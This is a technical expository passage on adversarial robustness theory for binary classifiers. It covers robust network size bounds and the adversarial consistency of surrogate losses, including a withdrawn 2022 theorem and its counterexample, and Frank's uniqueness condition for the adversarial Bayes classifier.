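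### When the data have a density everywhere

If the density is positive everywhere, the support is the whole space. There is no gap to extend labels into, so the neighbourhood optimal classifier is the Bayes classifier. In the earlier example of uniform inputs with η(x) = x, the boundary is at ½, so the region around the input 0.4 extends only 0.05 towards it, and the region around 0.49 only 0.005. Robust accuracy measured over these regions is 75 per cent, the same as ordinary accuracy. Against an adversary with a fixed radius of 0.05, it is about 70 per cent. When the support has no gaps, neighbourhood consistency adds only a guarantee against small patches of wrong labels near the data.

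A small amount of noise can therefore change the target a lot. Suppose half of the data sit at −1 with a negative label and half at +1 with a positive label. The neighbourhood optimal classifier switches at 0 and withstands any perturbation smaller than 1. Now suppose the negative inputs have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and the positive ones have noise with standard deviation 3σ. The support is then the whole line, however small σ is. Between the two groups, the classifier switches near −0.5, because the wider noise makes positive inputs more likely than negative ones just to the right of that point. An adversary with r = 0.7 can then cause errors on nearly all negative inputs, although a classifier that switches at 0 would still be almost perfectly robust.

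### Robust classifiers may need enormous networks

Separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but not that a network of practical size can represent it. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, studied this for ReLU networks, whose units output the larger of 0 and their input. For any small ε and any c between 0 and 1, they proved that the d-dimensional unit cube contains two sets with these properties:

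- The sets are at least 2ε apart, and a flat boundary separates them.
- Every ReLU network with fewer than about (1/(2ε))^((d−1)/6) parameters has a robust error above a positive constant at radius cε.

The constant does not depend on d. The result holds for every distribution on the two sets that does not heavily under-represent any part of them.

The proof uses data whose label can be determined from a single coordinate, which the adversary can make uninformative. With 2ε = 0.1, the first d − 1 coordinates form a grid with 10 positions along each axis. Each position holds one input with an arbitrary label, and the last coordinate is slightly above ½ for one label and slightly below it for the other. A linear classifier that uses only the last coordinate is perfectly accurate, and a learner can find a good one from a number of examples proportional to d. But the adversary can set that coordinate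 to exactly ½. A robust network must then infer the label from the grid position, and so must store 10^(d−1) unrelated labels. The number of parameters limits how many labellings a family of networks can produce, so some labellings require a huge network. Ignoring constant factors, the lower bound is ten billion parameters for d = 61 and about 10⁵¹² for d = 3,072.

The bound applies to any family of models whose VC dimension, a measure of their capacity to fit arbitrary labels, grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters. Nearest neighbours are r-consistent on these data, but they become robust only once the sample covers most of the grid.

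Fitting a known training set robustly takes far fewer parameters than classifying new examples robustly. Li and colleagues showed that about N·d parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for N separated examples in d dimensions if the perturbation radius r is less than a quarter of the distance between the classes. For the CIFAR-10 training set, this is about 150 million parameters. The near-perfect networks that Yang and colleagues trained with the test images are therefore weak evidence that a network of similar size could be robust on new images.

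Li and colleagues conjecture that robust accuracy drops on new images because of limited network size, not the training algorithm. Their theorem shows that this explanation is possible but does not establish it for photographs, because the theorem concerns the worst arrangement of labels, in which neighbouring positions have unrelated labels.

### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Images may vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10 dimensions for MNIST. For separated data on a sufficiently regular k-dimensional surface, they proved that a network of size about (√d/((1 − c)ε))^(k log d) is enough, up to constants in the exponent. The exponent now depends mainly on k instead of d. However, the result covers only perturbations that stay on the surface, and an ordinary pixel attack can leave it.

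They also proved a lower bound of order (1/(2ε√(d/k)))^(k/2), so exponential growth in k is unavoidable in the worst case. Neither bound is informative for MNIST. With the measured separation of 0.737, the lower bound is below 1. The upper bound is around 10¹³⁴ parameters at r = 0.1 if its unspecified constants equal 1.

### Later bounds on size

*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) proves a similar exponential lower bound on network size, assuming that a network of moderate size classifies unperturbed data accurately. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses a label hidden in one coordinate to show a limit on learning rather than on network size. In its example, a fully robust classifier exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn, but the given sample is too small to learn a robust one.

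Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) showed in *The Cost of Robustness* that the number of parameters a network needs to fit a training set robustly depends on ρ, the ratio of r to half the smallest distance between differently labelled examples. Robustness requires no extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors, when ρ is below 1/(5N√d), which is about one fourteen-millionth for N = 50,000 images with d = 3,072 values each. At ρ = 0.3 in Euclidean distance, the worst-case requirement for a dataset of this size is between roughly 850,000 and 4 billion parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. These totals include weights that are zero, which Li and colleagues did not count.

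Other work bounds how smooth a fitted function can be. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a "law of robustness" for networks that fit n noisy labels with error below the noise level. If the d-dimensional inputs satisfy an isoperimetric assumption and the parameters are not extremely large, a network with p parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(nd/p). A smooth fit therefore needs about nd parameters, or about one neuron per example in a network with one hidden layer. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the restriction on weight size for such networks, but its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

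The law concerns how smoothly a function fits its training data, not its robust error on new inputs. A large network is not necessarily smooth, either. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. By their measure of sensitivity, these models are not robust, no matter how many parameters they have.

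## Whether adversarial training minimises the robust error (2021–2023)

Even when a network is large enough to represent a robust classifier, training still has to find one. Adversarial training fits a real-valued function f by minimising the worst-case loss, which is the average of a surrogate loss φ at the most damaging perturbation of each input. It does not minimise the robust error directly because a small change to the network's parameters usually leaves every predicted label unchanged, so the number of errors usually has zero gradient.

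A loss φ is adversarially consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of functions f₁, f₂, … whose worst-case losses approach the lowest possible value also has robust errors that approach their lowest possible value. The definition assumes unlimited data and puts no restriction on the form of f, so neither more data nor a larger network can make an inconsistent loss consistent.

Without an adversary, the corresponding question has a simple answer, because one can choose f(x) separately at each point. If f(x) = α, the average loss at x is

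η(x)·φ(α) + (1 − η(x))·φ(−α).

For the logistic loss φ(α) = log(1 + e^(−α)), the best α is log(η/(1 − η)), which is positive exactly when +1 is the more probable label. At η = 0.9 it is about 2.2. Minimising the loss therefore leads to the Bayes classifier. A loss is called consistent if this holds for every distribution. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, restate the standard result that a convex loss differentiable at 0 is consistent if and only if its slope there is negative. Both the logistic loss and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − α) are consistent by this test.

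With an adversary, the loss at x depends on the values of f throughout the ball around x, so this argument no longer works. Two other results took its place: the existence of a classifier with the lowest robust error, and a description of the adversary's best strategy.

### Proofs that a best robust classifier exists

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, proved that some classifier achieves the lowest possible robust error if at least one of the two classes has a density. This needed proof because a quantity can approach a lower limit without ever reaching it, as 1/x² approaches 0 when x grows. They note that Yang and colleagues and Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri implicitly assumed that such a classifier exists when explaining their methods, although those papers' results do not depend on the assumption.

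The proof takes a sequence of classifiers whose robust errors approach the greatest lower bound and looks for a limiting classifier. The sequence may not converge. For example, each classifier could divide the space into finer stripes than the one before. But the robust error depends only on two enlarged regions, the points within r of a +1 label and the points within r of a −1 label. Enlarging a region by r removes any finer detail and leaves a boundary of zero volume. Some subsequence of the enlarged regions therefore converges everywhere except on a set of zero volume, and such a set has zero probability under a class with a density. The limit of the classifiers then has the lowest robust error.

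Awasthi and colleagues also showed that thin features are never needed to reach the lowest robust error, because at least one classifier with that error places every point it labels +1 in a ball of radius r that it labels +1 throughout. The NeurIPS version of their paper did not assume a density. The extended version adds this assumption and corrects two other errors.

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, proved under mild technical conditions that some classifier attains the lowest robust error, even if the data have no density. Their adversary can move inputs by any distance less than r. Whether it can also move them by exactly r matters only in borderline cases. If the data sit at −1 and +1 with opposite labels and r = 1, an adversary who can move inputs by exactly r can bring both to 0, so the lowest robust error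 is ½. It is 0 if the distance must be less than 1.

The robust error exceeds the ordinary error by the probability that an input is correctly classified but lies within r of the decision boundary. Bungert and colleagues treat this excess as r times a weighted perimeter, which penalises the boundary's length. A constant classifier has no boundary, so its penalty is zero. This is why it had a lower robust error than the Bayes classifier in the earlier example with the noisy middle stretch.

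This form implies that if two regions are both optimal choices for the label +1, their union and intersection are too. There is therefore a largest and a smallest optimal region. The form also implies that, in Euclidean space, at least one optimal classifier has a smooth boundary, even if the Bayes classifier's boundary is very irregular.

### An adversary who moves whole distributions

In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) described an adversary that replaces the distribution of each class with another one, rather than moving inputs one at a time in response to a classifier. The new distribution must be within r of the old one in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which means that the old one can be turned into the new one by moving every part of its probability by at most r.

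Their minimax theorem relates the two sides:

lowest robust error of any classifier = highest Bayes error of any such pair of moved distributions.

The two sides of the equation correspond to different orders of play. On the left, the learner chooses a classifier and the adversary responds to it. On the right, the adversary moves the data first, and the learner then fits the best ordinary classifier to the moved data. The theorem implies that neither player gains by going second.

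Suppose the two classes are equally likely, with negative inputs uniform on 0 to 1 and positive inputs uniform on 1 to 2, and let r = 0.1. A classifier that switches at 1 is vulnerable on inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, so its robust error is 0.1. An adversary who must move before the classifier is chosen can shift the negative inputs between 0.8 and 1 right by 0.1, and the positive inputs between 1 and 1.2 left by 0.1. Both groups are then uniform between 0.9 and 1.1, where no classifier can do better than guessing. They make up a fifth of the data, so the Bayes error on the shifted data is also 0.1. Since the two values agree, the classifier and the attack are both optimal.

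For equally likely classes, this amounts to the pairing of nearby inputs that Bhagoji and colleagues used for their bound. Pydi and Jog extended it to classes of unequal size. They also dealt with a technical problem in the definition of the robust error. When an adversary can move inputs by exactly r, the set of vulnerable inputs can be so irregular that the usual (Borel) theory of probability cannot assign it a probability. They report that neglecting such problems had led to incorrect proofs.

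### No convex loss is safe on every distribution

In May 2022, Meunier and colleagues showed that the usual losses are not adversarially consistent. Their argument uses a single point x where the labels +1 and −1 are equally likely. The average loss there is [φ(α) + φ(−α)]/2. For a convex loss, this is lowest at α = 0, because the average of a convex function at α and −α is at least its value at 0. A function can therefore come close to the lowest worst-case loss by taking values near 0 throughout the ball around x. If some of these values are slightly positive and others slightly negative, the adversary can always reach the wrong label. The robust error is then 1, while that of a constant classifier is ½.

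Some non-convex losses fail for the same reason. For the sigmoid loss φ(α) = 1/(1 + e^α), the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is ½ at every α, so values near 0 are again as good as any others. Meunier and colleagues proposed shifting this loss to the right by some τ > 0, giving φ(α) = 1/(1 + e^(α−τ)), so that values near 0 have a higher average loss than large positive or negative ones. They proved that the shifted loss works at single points, a property called calibration, but could not prove that it works on every distribution.

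Their paper also clears up a disagreement about when f(x) = 0 counts as an error. Several earlier papers had counted it as wrong for both labels. Under that convention, convex losses fail even without an adversary, because f(x) = 0 minimises them when the labels are equally likely. Meunier and colleagues instead assign 0 to one of the two labels, as earlier theory had done.

When the lowest possible robust error is 0, as on r-separated data, losses that are consistent in the ordinary sense are also adversarially consistent. For a decreasing loss this follows from a short calculation. Whenever the adversary succeeds, the loss at the moved point is at least φ(0), so

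robust error ≤ worst-case loss / φ(0).

On r-separated data, multiplying a robust classifier by a large enough constant brings the worst-case loss arbitrarily close to 0. Any function with a low worst-case loss also has a low robust error. With the logistic loss, for which φ(0) is 0.693, a worst-case loss of 0.01 guarantees a robust error of at most 1.4 per cent. The convex losses can therefore fail only where the classes overlap or come within 2r of each other.

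### The theorem of June 2022 and its withdrawal

A month later, Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) announced a much more favourable result in *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification*. They stated that if both classes have a density, a loss is adversarially consistent exactly when it is consistent in the ordinary sense. This would have covered the logistic and hinge losses and most others in common use.

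The two papers did not seem to contradict each other, because Meunier and colleagues had placed all the data at one point, and such a distribution has no density. One could reasonably suspect that the failure occurred only with point masses. Frank and Niles-Weed called the density assumption one of the main limitations of their work, and expected the theorem to hold for other distributions once someone had extended the minimax theorems to them.

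Their proof had three steps:

1. A minimax theorem also holds for the surrogate loss, and one pair of moved distributions is the worst for every loss at once.
2. If a sequence of functions minimises the worst-case loss, it also minimises the ordinary loss on these moved data. For a consistent loss, it therefore minimises the ordinary error on them.
3. Since the lowest ordinary error on the moved data equals the lowest robust error, the sequence minimises the robust error.

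The third step is wrong because the moved distributions are a fixed attack, chosen before the adversary sees the classifier. A classifier can do as well as possible against this attack and still be vulnerable to others. Meunier and colleagues had proved a result like the second step for some losses similar to the sigmoid, and had warned that it was much weaker than consistency.

Frank and Niles-Weed withdrew the paper in May 2023 because of the error in its main theorem. That month they released a corrected theory, *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023), which includes a counterexample adapted from the one by Meunier and colleagues.

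### Both classes uniform on one ball

In the counterexample, the two classes are equally likely, and the inputs of both are uniform on the same ball of radius R. The adversary's radius is r = 2R, so it can move any input to any other point in the ball. The inputs contain no information about the labels, so the best possible robust error is ½, which any constant classifier achieves.

Now let fₙ equal 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. If an input has the label −1, the adversary moves it to the centre, where fₙ is positive. If it has the label +1, the adversary puts it at any other point, where fₙ is negative. The attack always succeeds, so the robust error is 1 for every n.

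The worst-case loss does not show this, because in both cases the loss at the moved point is φ(−1/n), which is log(1 + e^(1/n)) for the logistic loss. As n grows, this approaches log 2, the lowest possible value.

| Function | Worst-case logistic loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1.313 | 1 |
| f₁₀ | 0.744 | 1 |
| f₁₀₀ | 0.698 | 1 |
| f = 0 everywhere | 0.693 | ½ |

The function that equals 0 everywhere gives every input the label −1, so perturbations cannot change its predictions. But some functions arbitrarily close to it have the worst possible robust error. It is therefore not enough to check that functions with the lowest worst-case loss also have the lowest robust error.

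The uniform distribution on a ball has a constant density. Assuming that the data have a density therefore does not make convex losses adversarially consistent, and the theorem of June 2022 is false. The result is the same if fₙ is positive on a small ball around the centre instead of only at the centre, or if it changes continuously from 1/n to −1/n, as the output of a neural network would.

The example also shows the gap in the earlier proof. Because the labels are already pure chance, leaving the data unchanged is an optimal attack in the sense of the minimax theorem. Every classifier, including the one given by fₙ, has an error of ½ against this fixed attack, so achieving the lowest possible error against it does not show that a classifier is robust.

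The counterexample assumes that the adversary can cross the whole distribution and that the labels are pure noise. These assumptions are extreme, but the same problem can occur when they hold for only part of a dataset. Suppose 10 per cent of the data lie in such a ball and the rest, far away from it, are r-separated. Functions whose worst-case logistic loss approaches its minimum can then have a robust error of 10 per cent, although 5 per cent is possible. The counterexample shows only that a low loss does not exclude functions like fₙ, not that a training algorithm would produce them.

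For the hinge loss, the failure comes entirely from placing the threshold at exactly 0. Restricting f to values between −1 and 1 never increases this loss. On that range, the worst-case hinge loss is twice the average robust error over all thresholds from −1 to 1, where the classifier for threshold t predicts +1 if f(x) is at least t. This follows from a convex reformulation of the problem that Bungert and colleagues proved exact. If the worst-case loss is close to its minimum, most thresholds therefore give nearly the best robust error, but 0 can be an exception. With f₁₀, thresholds between −0.1 and 0.1 give a robust error of 1, and all others give ½. In principle, a learner could avoid the failure by comparing several thresholds on new data.

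### The condition a loss must meet

The corrected theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed applies to any continuous, nonnegative loss that never increases and tends to 0 as α grows. Such a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

inf over α of [φ(α) + φ(−α)]/2 < φ(0).

The left side is the lowest average loss at a point where both labels are equally likely. The right side is the loss there from outputting 0, which favours neither label. The condition requires that committing to one of the labels can give a strictly lower average loss than outputting 0. The table applies this test to five losses.

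| Loss | φ(α) | φ(0) | Lowest average | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − α) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−α)) | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^α) | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| ρ-margin | min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ)) | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 1/(1 + e^(α−1)) | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |

The ρ-margin loss is 1 for every wrong answer, falls linearly between 0 and ρ, and is 0 beyond that. At α = ρ, the loss is 0 for one label and 1 for the other, so the average is 0.5. The shifted sigmoid approaches the same average as α goes to infinity and passes the test for every τ > 0, which confirms a conjecture by Meunier and colleagues. No convex loss can pass, because its average is never below φ(0).

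The withdrawn paper had listed the hinge, sigmoid and ρ-margin losses as adversarially consistent, but only the ρ-margin loss is. It also stated that a function's excess robust error is never more than its excess worst-case hinge loss. This is false on the uniform ball, where f₁₀ has a worst-case hinge loss of 1.1, which is 0.1 above the minimum of 1, but a robust error 0.5 above the minimum.

### Why the minimisers must stay away from zero

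The condition is equivalent to a gap around 0, meaning that for some a > 0, the best value of α at a point has absolute value at least a for every η. For the ρ-margin loss, the best values have absolute value at least ρ. For the shifted sigmoid, they are infinite. The logistic loss has no such gap, because its best value is 0.04 at η = 0.51 and 0 at η = ½.

This matters because the robust error changes abruptly at 0 but the loss does not. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that if a sequence of functions minimises the worst-case loss, the fixed optimal attack becomes, in the limit, the attack that causes the greatest loss. To draw a conclusion about the robust error, they need it to cause the most errors too. If the values of f are close to 0, another attack can change their signs while hardly affecting the loss, as happens on the uniform ball.

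The gap rules this out. For some small c > 0, values of f between −c and c now give an expected loss at least a fixed amount above the minimum, so fewer and fewer of the moved inputs can have such values. If an input with the label +1 has f above c after being moved, another attack that brought f to 0 or below would raise its loss from less than φ(c) to at least φ(0). Since the fixed attack is nearly the most damaging in terms of loss, this can happen on only a vanishing share of the inputs. The robust error therefore approaches the ordinary error on the moved data, which is the lowest possible robust error by the minimax theorem. This argument does not require the data to have a density, because Frank and Niles-Weed also extended the minimax theorem of Pydi and Jog to distributions without one.

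On the uniform ball, the ρ-margin loss correctly shows that the functions fₙ are bad. Their worst-case loss is 1 for every n, compared with ½ for the constant function with value ρ.

### From consistency to a usable guarantee

Consistency alone does not tell a user how low the loss must be. For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed prove the simple bound

Lᵣ(f) − lowest Lᵣ ≤ worst-case loss of f − lowest worst-case loss.

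If training brings the worst-case loss to within 0.02 of its minimum, the robust error is at most 2 percentage points above the best possible. This follows because the ρ-margin loss is never smaller than the count of errors, and the two have the same minimum. Frank and Niles-Weed left bounds for other losses open, and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) later took up the problem, again using optimal attacks.

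The losses with these guarantees are harder to optimise. The ρ-margin loss is flat wherever the answer is wrong, so a training example that the adversary can push past the boundary contributes no gradient. The shifted sigmoid is nearly flat where the answer is wrong by a wide margin, whereas a convex loss still has a substantial slope there. Losing convexity matters less for neural networks than for linear models, because the training problem is already non-convex in the network's parameters. These properties do not establish whether the consistent losses work better in experiments.

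The theorem also assumes that f can be any function, but a network of fixed size can represent only some functions. In the withdrawn paper, Frank and Niles-Weed cite a 2021 result by Awasthi and others on linear functions in the plane whose weight vectors have length at most 1. For this family, no continuous loss is adversarially consistent, so even the ρ-margin loss can lead to a function with more robust error than necessary. Results on unrestricted functions are therefore more relevant to very large networks and other non-parametric methods than to small models.

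The condition on φ concerns all distributions at once. Frank points out that a convex loss may still be adversarially consistent on a particular distribution. This depends on whether the adversarial Bayes classifier for that distribution is essentially unique.

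## When convex losses work: data with a density and an essentially unique best classifier (2024–2025)

Without an adversary, the Bayes classifier is unique if any two classifiers with the lowest error differ only on a set of inputs with zero probability. This definition does not suit robustness, because changing the label at a single point can make every input within r of it vulnerable. Frank (2024) proposed a definition that does in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*. A companion paper showed that, for data with a density, convex losses are adversarially consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique in this new sense.

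### Best classifiers that count as the same

A classifier can be described by the set A of points that it labels +1. Two adversarial Bayes classifiers A₁ and A₂ are equivalent up to degeneracy if every set A with

A₁ ∩ A₂ ⊂ A ⊂ A₁ ∪ A₂

is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. In other words, one can relabel the points on which they disagree in any pattern without raising the robust error. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if every two adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

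In one of Frank's examples, inputs range from −1 to 1. A tenth of the data have the label −1 and are spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. The rest have the label +1 and are spread evenly over the remainder of the range. At r = 0.15, the classifier that always answers +1 has the lowest possible robust error, 10 per cent. Relabelling any part of the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 as −1 does not change this, because the positive inputs are too far away to be affected and every negative input still lies within r of a point labelled +1. There are therefore infinitely many best classifiers, all of them equivalent, but they differ in ordinary accuracy. Labelling the whole interval −1 reduces the ordinary error from 10 to 6 per cent, so choosing well among the best classifiers can reduce the accuracy lost to robustness.

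By contrast, both constant classifiers are optimal for the uniform ball used as a counterexample in 2023. They are not equivalent, because the classifier that predicts +1 only at the centre lies between them and has robust error 1.

### The condition for convex losses

Frank's theorem concerns losses that are consistent in the ordinary sense and for which an output of 0 is optimal when both labels are equally likely. These include the logistic, hinge and exponential losses and the non-convex sigmoid loss. If the inputs have a density, such a loss is adversarially consistent on their distribution exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

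The condition does not depend on the loss, so for any given distribution with a density, either all of these losses are adversarially consistent or none are. If the logistic loss fails, the hinge loss will too. Switching to the ρ-margin loss can restore consistency because it is adversarially consistent on every distribution.

### Two Gaussians with different means

Suppose the two classes are equally likely and each is Gaussian with variance 1. The negative class has mean 0 and the positive class has mean 2. The Bayes classifier predicts −1 for inputs below 1 and +1 for inputs above it, and its ordinary error is 0.159.

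To find the best classifiers at radius r, let p₋ and p₊ be the densities of the two classes, each multiplied by the probability of its class. If a classifier switches from −1 to +1 at a point a, the negative inputs above a − r and the positive inputs below a + r are vulnerable. Moving the switch slightly to the right protects some negative inputs near a − r and exposes some positive ones near a + r. At the best position the two effects cancel:

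p₊(a + r) = p₋(a − r).

For these Gaussians the only solution is a = 1, unless r is exactly 1. A switch in the opposite direction can satisfy a similar equation, but it gives a maximum of the robust error instead of a minimum. The remaining candidates are the classifier that switches at 1 and the two constant classifiers. The switching classifier has robust error Φ(r − 1), where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function, and each constant classifier has robust error ½. At r = 1 the equation holds for every a, and a switch from −1 to +1 at any point has robust error ½.

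| r | Best classifiers | Lowest robust error | Unique up to degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switch at 1 | 0.159 | Yes |
| 0.5 | Switch at 1 | 0.309 | Yes |
| 0.9 | Switch at 1 | 0.460 | Yes |
| 1 | Switch at any point, always +1, always −1 | 0.5 | No |
| Above 1 | Always +1, always −1 | 0.5 | No |

In general, the best classifier for two such Gaussians is essentially unique as long as r is less than half the distance between their means. Convex losses are adversarially consistent at these radii but not at larger ones.

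Frank shows the failure with functions fₙ that equal 1/n at the point 1 and −1/n everywhere else. At r = 1, their worst-case logistic loss approaches log 2, the lowest possible value, as n grows. But for every n, the adversary can get every positive input and 48 per cent of the negative ones misclassified, so the robust error stays at 0.74.

### The test on the moved data

The minimax theorem of Pydi and Jog gives another way to check uniqueness. An optimal attack moves each class by at most r to make the Bayes error on the moved data as high as possible, and η*(x) is the probability of the label +1 at x after the move. For data with a density and r > 0, Frank proves that the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when, under some optimal attack, the points with η* = ½ have probability zero.

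In the Gaussian example, the best attack for r below 1 shifts each class by r towards the other. At r = 0.5, the shifted classes have means 0.5 and 1.5, and the two labels are equally likely only at the point 1, which has probability zero. At r = 1, the shifted classes coincide, so the two labels are equally likely everywhere.

Equivalently, uniqueness holds exactly when all best classifiers leave the same share of negative inputs vulnerable. The two constant classifiers fail this condition, since one leaves all negative inputs vulnerable and the other leaves none.

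The connection with training comes from how convex losses behave near 0. Unlike the ρ-margin loss, the logistic loss can have a best output close to 0, but only where η* is close to ½. If ties have probability zero, a narrow enough band around ½ contains almost none of the moved data. Outside the band, an output near 0 or with the wrong sign raises the loss above its minimum by at least a fixed amount, so the argument that Frank and Niles-Weed used for losses such as the ρ-margin loss works on almost all of the moved data.

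If ties have positive probability, Frank constructs functions with nearly minimal loss but a higher robust error than necessary. An output of 0 is optimal at the ties, so replacing it with 1/n at some points and −1/n at others hardly changes the loss when n is large. When uniqueness fails, some pattern of these signs between the smallest and the largest adversarial Bayes classifier gives the higher robust error.

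### Equal means and different spreads

Uniqueness can also hold at every radius. Suppose both classes are equally likely and have mean 0, but the positive inputs have standard deviation 1 and the negative ones 2. The best classifier then assigns +1 to inputs within distance b of 0 and −1 to those farther out, where b is the larger solution of p₊(b − r) = p₋(b + r).

| r | b | Lowest robust error |
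|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 0.339 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 0.455 |
| 1 | 3.57 | 0.494 |

The constant classifiers never become optimal, because the density of the positive class falls much faster with distance from 0 than that of the negative class. For any r, labelling the points beyond b as −1 protects more negative inputs than it exposes positive ones. Frank shows that uniqueness holds for every r on this distribution, so a consistent convex loss is also adversarially consistent on it.

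Requiring robustness still changes the best classifier considerably. At r = 0.5, the best robust classifier's boundary is almost 1 farther out than the Bayes classifier's. Keeping the Bayes classifier would give a robust error of 0.52, slightly worse than always predicting the same class.

### Confident labels do not guarantee uniqueness

In another of Frank's examples, uniqueness fails at every positive radius. The inputs are uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and the label is +1 with probability ¼ to the left of 0 and ¾ to the right. The Bayes classifier is unique and switches at 0, with an ordinary error of ¼.

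For r up to ⅓, a classifier that switches from −1 to +1 anywhere between −r and r has the lowest possible robust error, ¼ + ¾r. All inputs within r of the switch are vulnerable, and moving the switch within this range changes neither the number of vulnerable inputs nor the error rate on the rest. But classifiers between two of these are generally worse, because mixing labels between the two switch points makes inputs on both sides vulnerable.

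On the original data, the probability of each label always differs from ½ by at least ¼. An optimal attack, however, moves the inputs labelled −1 between −2r and 0 to the right by r, and the inputs labelled +1 between 0 and 2r to the left by r. Both groups then cover the interval from −r to r with equal density, so at r = 0.1, 15 per cent of the data end up where the two labels are equally likely. Functions that alternate finely between 1/n and −1/n on this interval, with suitable values elsewhere, have a logistic loss that approaches the minimum as n grows, but their robust error is 40 per cent, compared with an achievable 32.5 per cent.

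Between these extremes, uniqueness can fail at just one radius. Frank considers inputs between −1 and 1 with p₋(x) = (1 + x)/6 and p₊(x) = (1 − x)/3, so that two thirds of the labels are +1. Below r ≈ 0.225, the best classifier switches labels once, and above it, the best classifier always answers +1. The two classifiers tie at that radius, so uniqueness fails only there. Frank observes that when the classes have unequal probabilities, uniqueness often fails at only a few radii, but there is still no general explanation.

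### What holds without a density

Frank's proof uses the density to derive an optimal attack without ties from uniqueness, and to find a bad pattern of signs when uniqueness fails. It does not need the density to show that an optimal attack without ties makes the loss consistent, so every consistent loss is adversarially consistent on any distribution that has such an attack. This includes the distributions discussed earlier whose lowest robust error is zero, because no attack can produce a tie on them.

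Without a density, equivalence up to degeneracy may not even be a coherent way of grouping classifiers. Frank gives an example with two equally likely inputs, −r with the label −1 and r with the label +1. The adversary can move both to 0, so the lowest robust error is ½. Three of the best classifiers answer +1 in these places:

- at every point above 0;
- at 0 and every point above it;
- everywhere.

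The classifier that answers +1 only above 0 and the one that answers +1 from 0 upwards differ only at 0, so they are equivalent. The second is also equivalent to the classifier that answers +1 everywhere, because any classifier between them keeps the input at r safe. But the first is not equivalent to the classifier that answers +1 everywhere, because a classifier between them can answer +1 at a few points just below 0 and still answer -1 at 0, which makes both inputs vulnerable. Frank suggests that for such distributions one could define uniqueness by the test on the moved data instead.

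This gap matters for data that lie on a low-dimensional surface, as images may, because such data have no density. If the classes are more than 2r apart on the surface, convex losses are consistent. If they are closer, convex losses are still consistent when some optimal attack produces no ties. When every optimal attack produces ties, the theorem does not show that the loss fails. Adding a little noise to the inputs gives them a density, but the theorem then applies to the noisy distribution, not the original one.

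### How low the loss must be

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank's 2025 paper, bounds the robust error of a function whose worst-case loss is still some distance above its minimum. The bound is simplest if the labels remain clearly unbalanced after an optimal attack on the loss, so that |η* − ½| is at least some α > 0 on all of the moved data. Statisticians call this Massart's noise condition when it applies to the original data. Let C(η) be the lowest average loss at a point with label probability η. Then

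excess robust error ≤ 2.62 × excess worst-case loss / [φ(0) − C(½ − α)],

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value and 2.62 is (3 + √5)/2 rounded.

The form is linear because each avoidable error adds at least a minimum amount of loss. Suppose an input is classified correctly under the fixed attack but would be misclassified under another. If the output at the moved point has the correct sign and is far from 0, the more successful attack raises the loss by a fixed amount. If the output is close to 0, the loss is already higher than necessary, because the labels there are unbalanced.

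For example, let the inputs be uniform on two intervals at least 2r apart, with 25 per cent positive labels on one and 75 per cent on the other. The adversary gains nothing by moving the inputs, so α is ¼. The excess robust error is then at most 20 times the excess logistic loss and at most 5.2 times the excess hinge loss. The step distribution on a single interval has the same label probabilities, but no such bound applies because the attack creates ties where the two halves meet.

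For losses that are adversarially consistent on every distribution, α can be 0, and the factor is then 11.3 for the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1 and 5.2 for the ρ-margin loss. Frank and Niles-Weed had already proved a factor of 1 for the ρ-margin loss, so the constant in the general bound is probably larger than necessary.

If η* comes arbitrarily close to ½ but equals it only with probability zero, a weaker bound applies, which depends on how much of the moved data has η* near ½. For two equally likely Gaussians with variance 1 and means D apart, where D is at most √2, the share of the moved data with |η* − ½| ≤ z is at most 16z/(D − 2r). This estimate grows without limit as r approaches D/2, where uniqueness fails.

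The resulting guarantee is too weak to use in practice. With D = 1 and r = 0.25, the bound ensures a robust error within 10 percentage points of the best only if the worst-case logistic loss is within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its minimum. For the hinge loss, the worst-case loss must be within about 8 × 10⁻⁷ of its minimum. The paper leaves open how much these bounds can be improved.

Consistency is unavoidably a weaker guarantee near the radius where uniqueness fails. In the example with means 0 and 2, the logistic loss is adversarially consistent at r = 0.99. But at that radius, the functions fₙ that are positive only at the point 1 have a robust error of 0.74, compared with a best possible value of 0.496, even though their worst-case loss is within about 0.00005 of the minimum. Training would have to bring the loss closer to the minimum than that to rule out these functions.

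### Calculations in one dimension and boundaries in several

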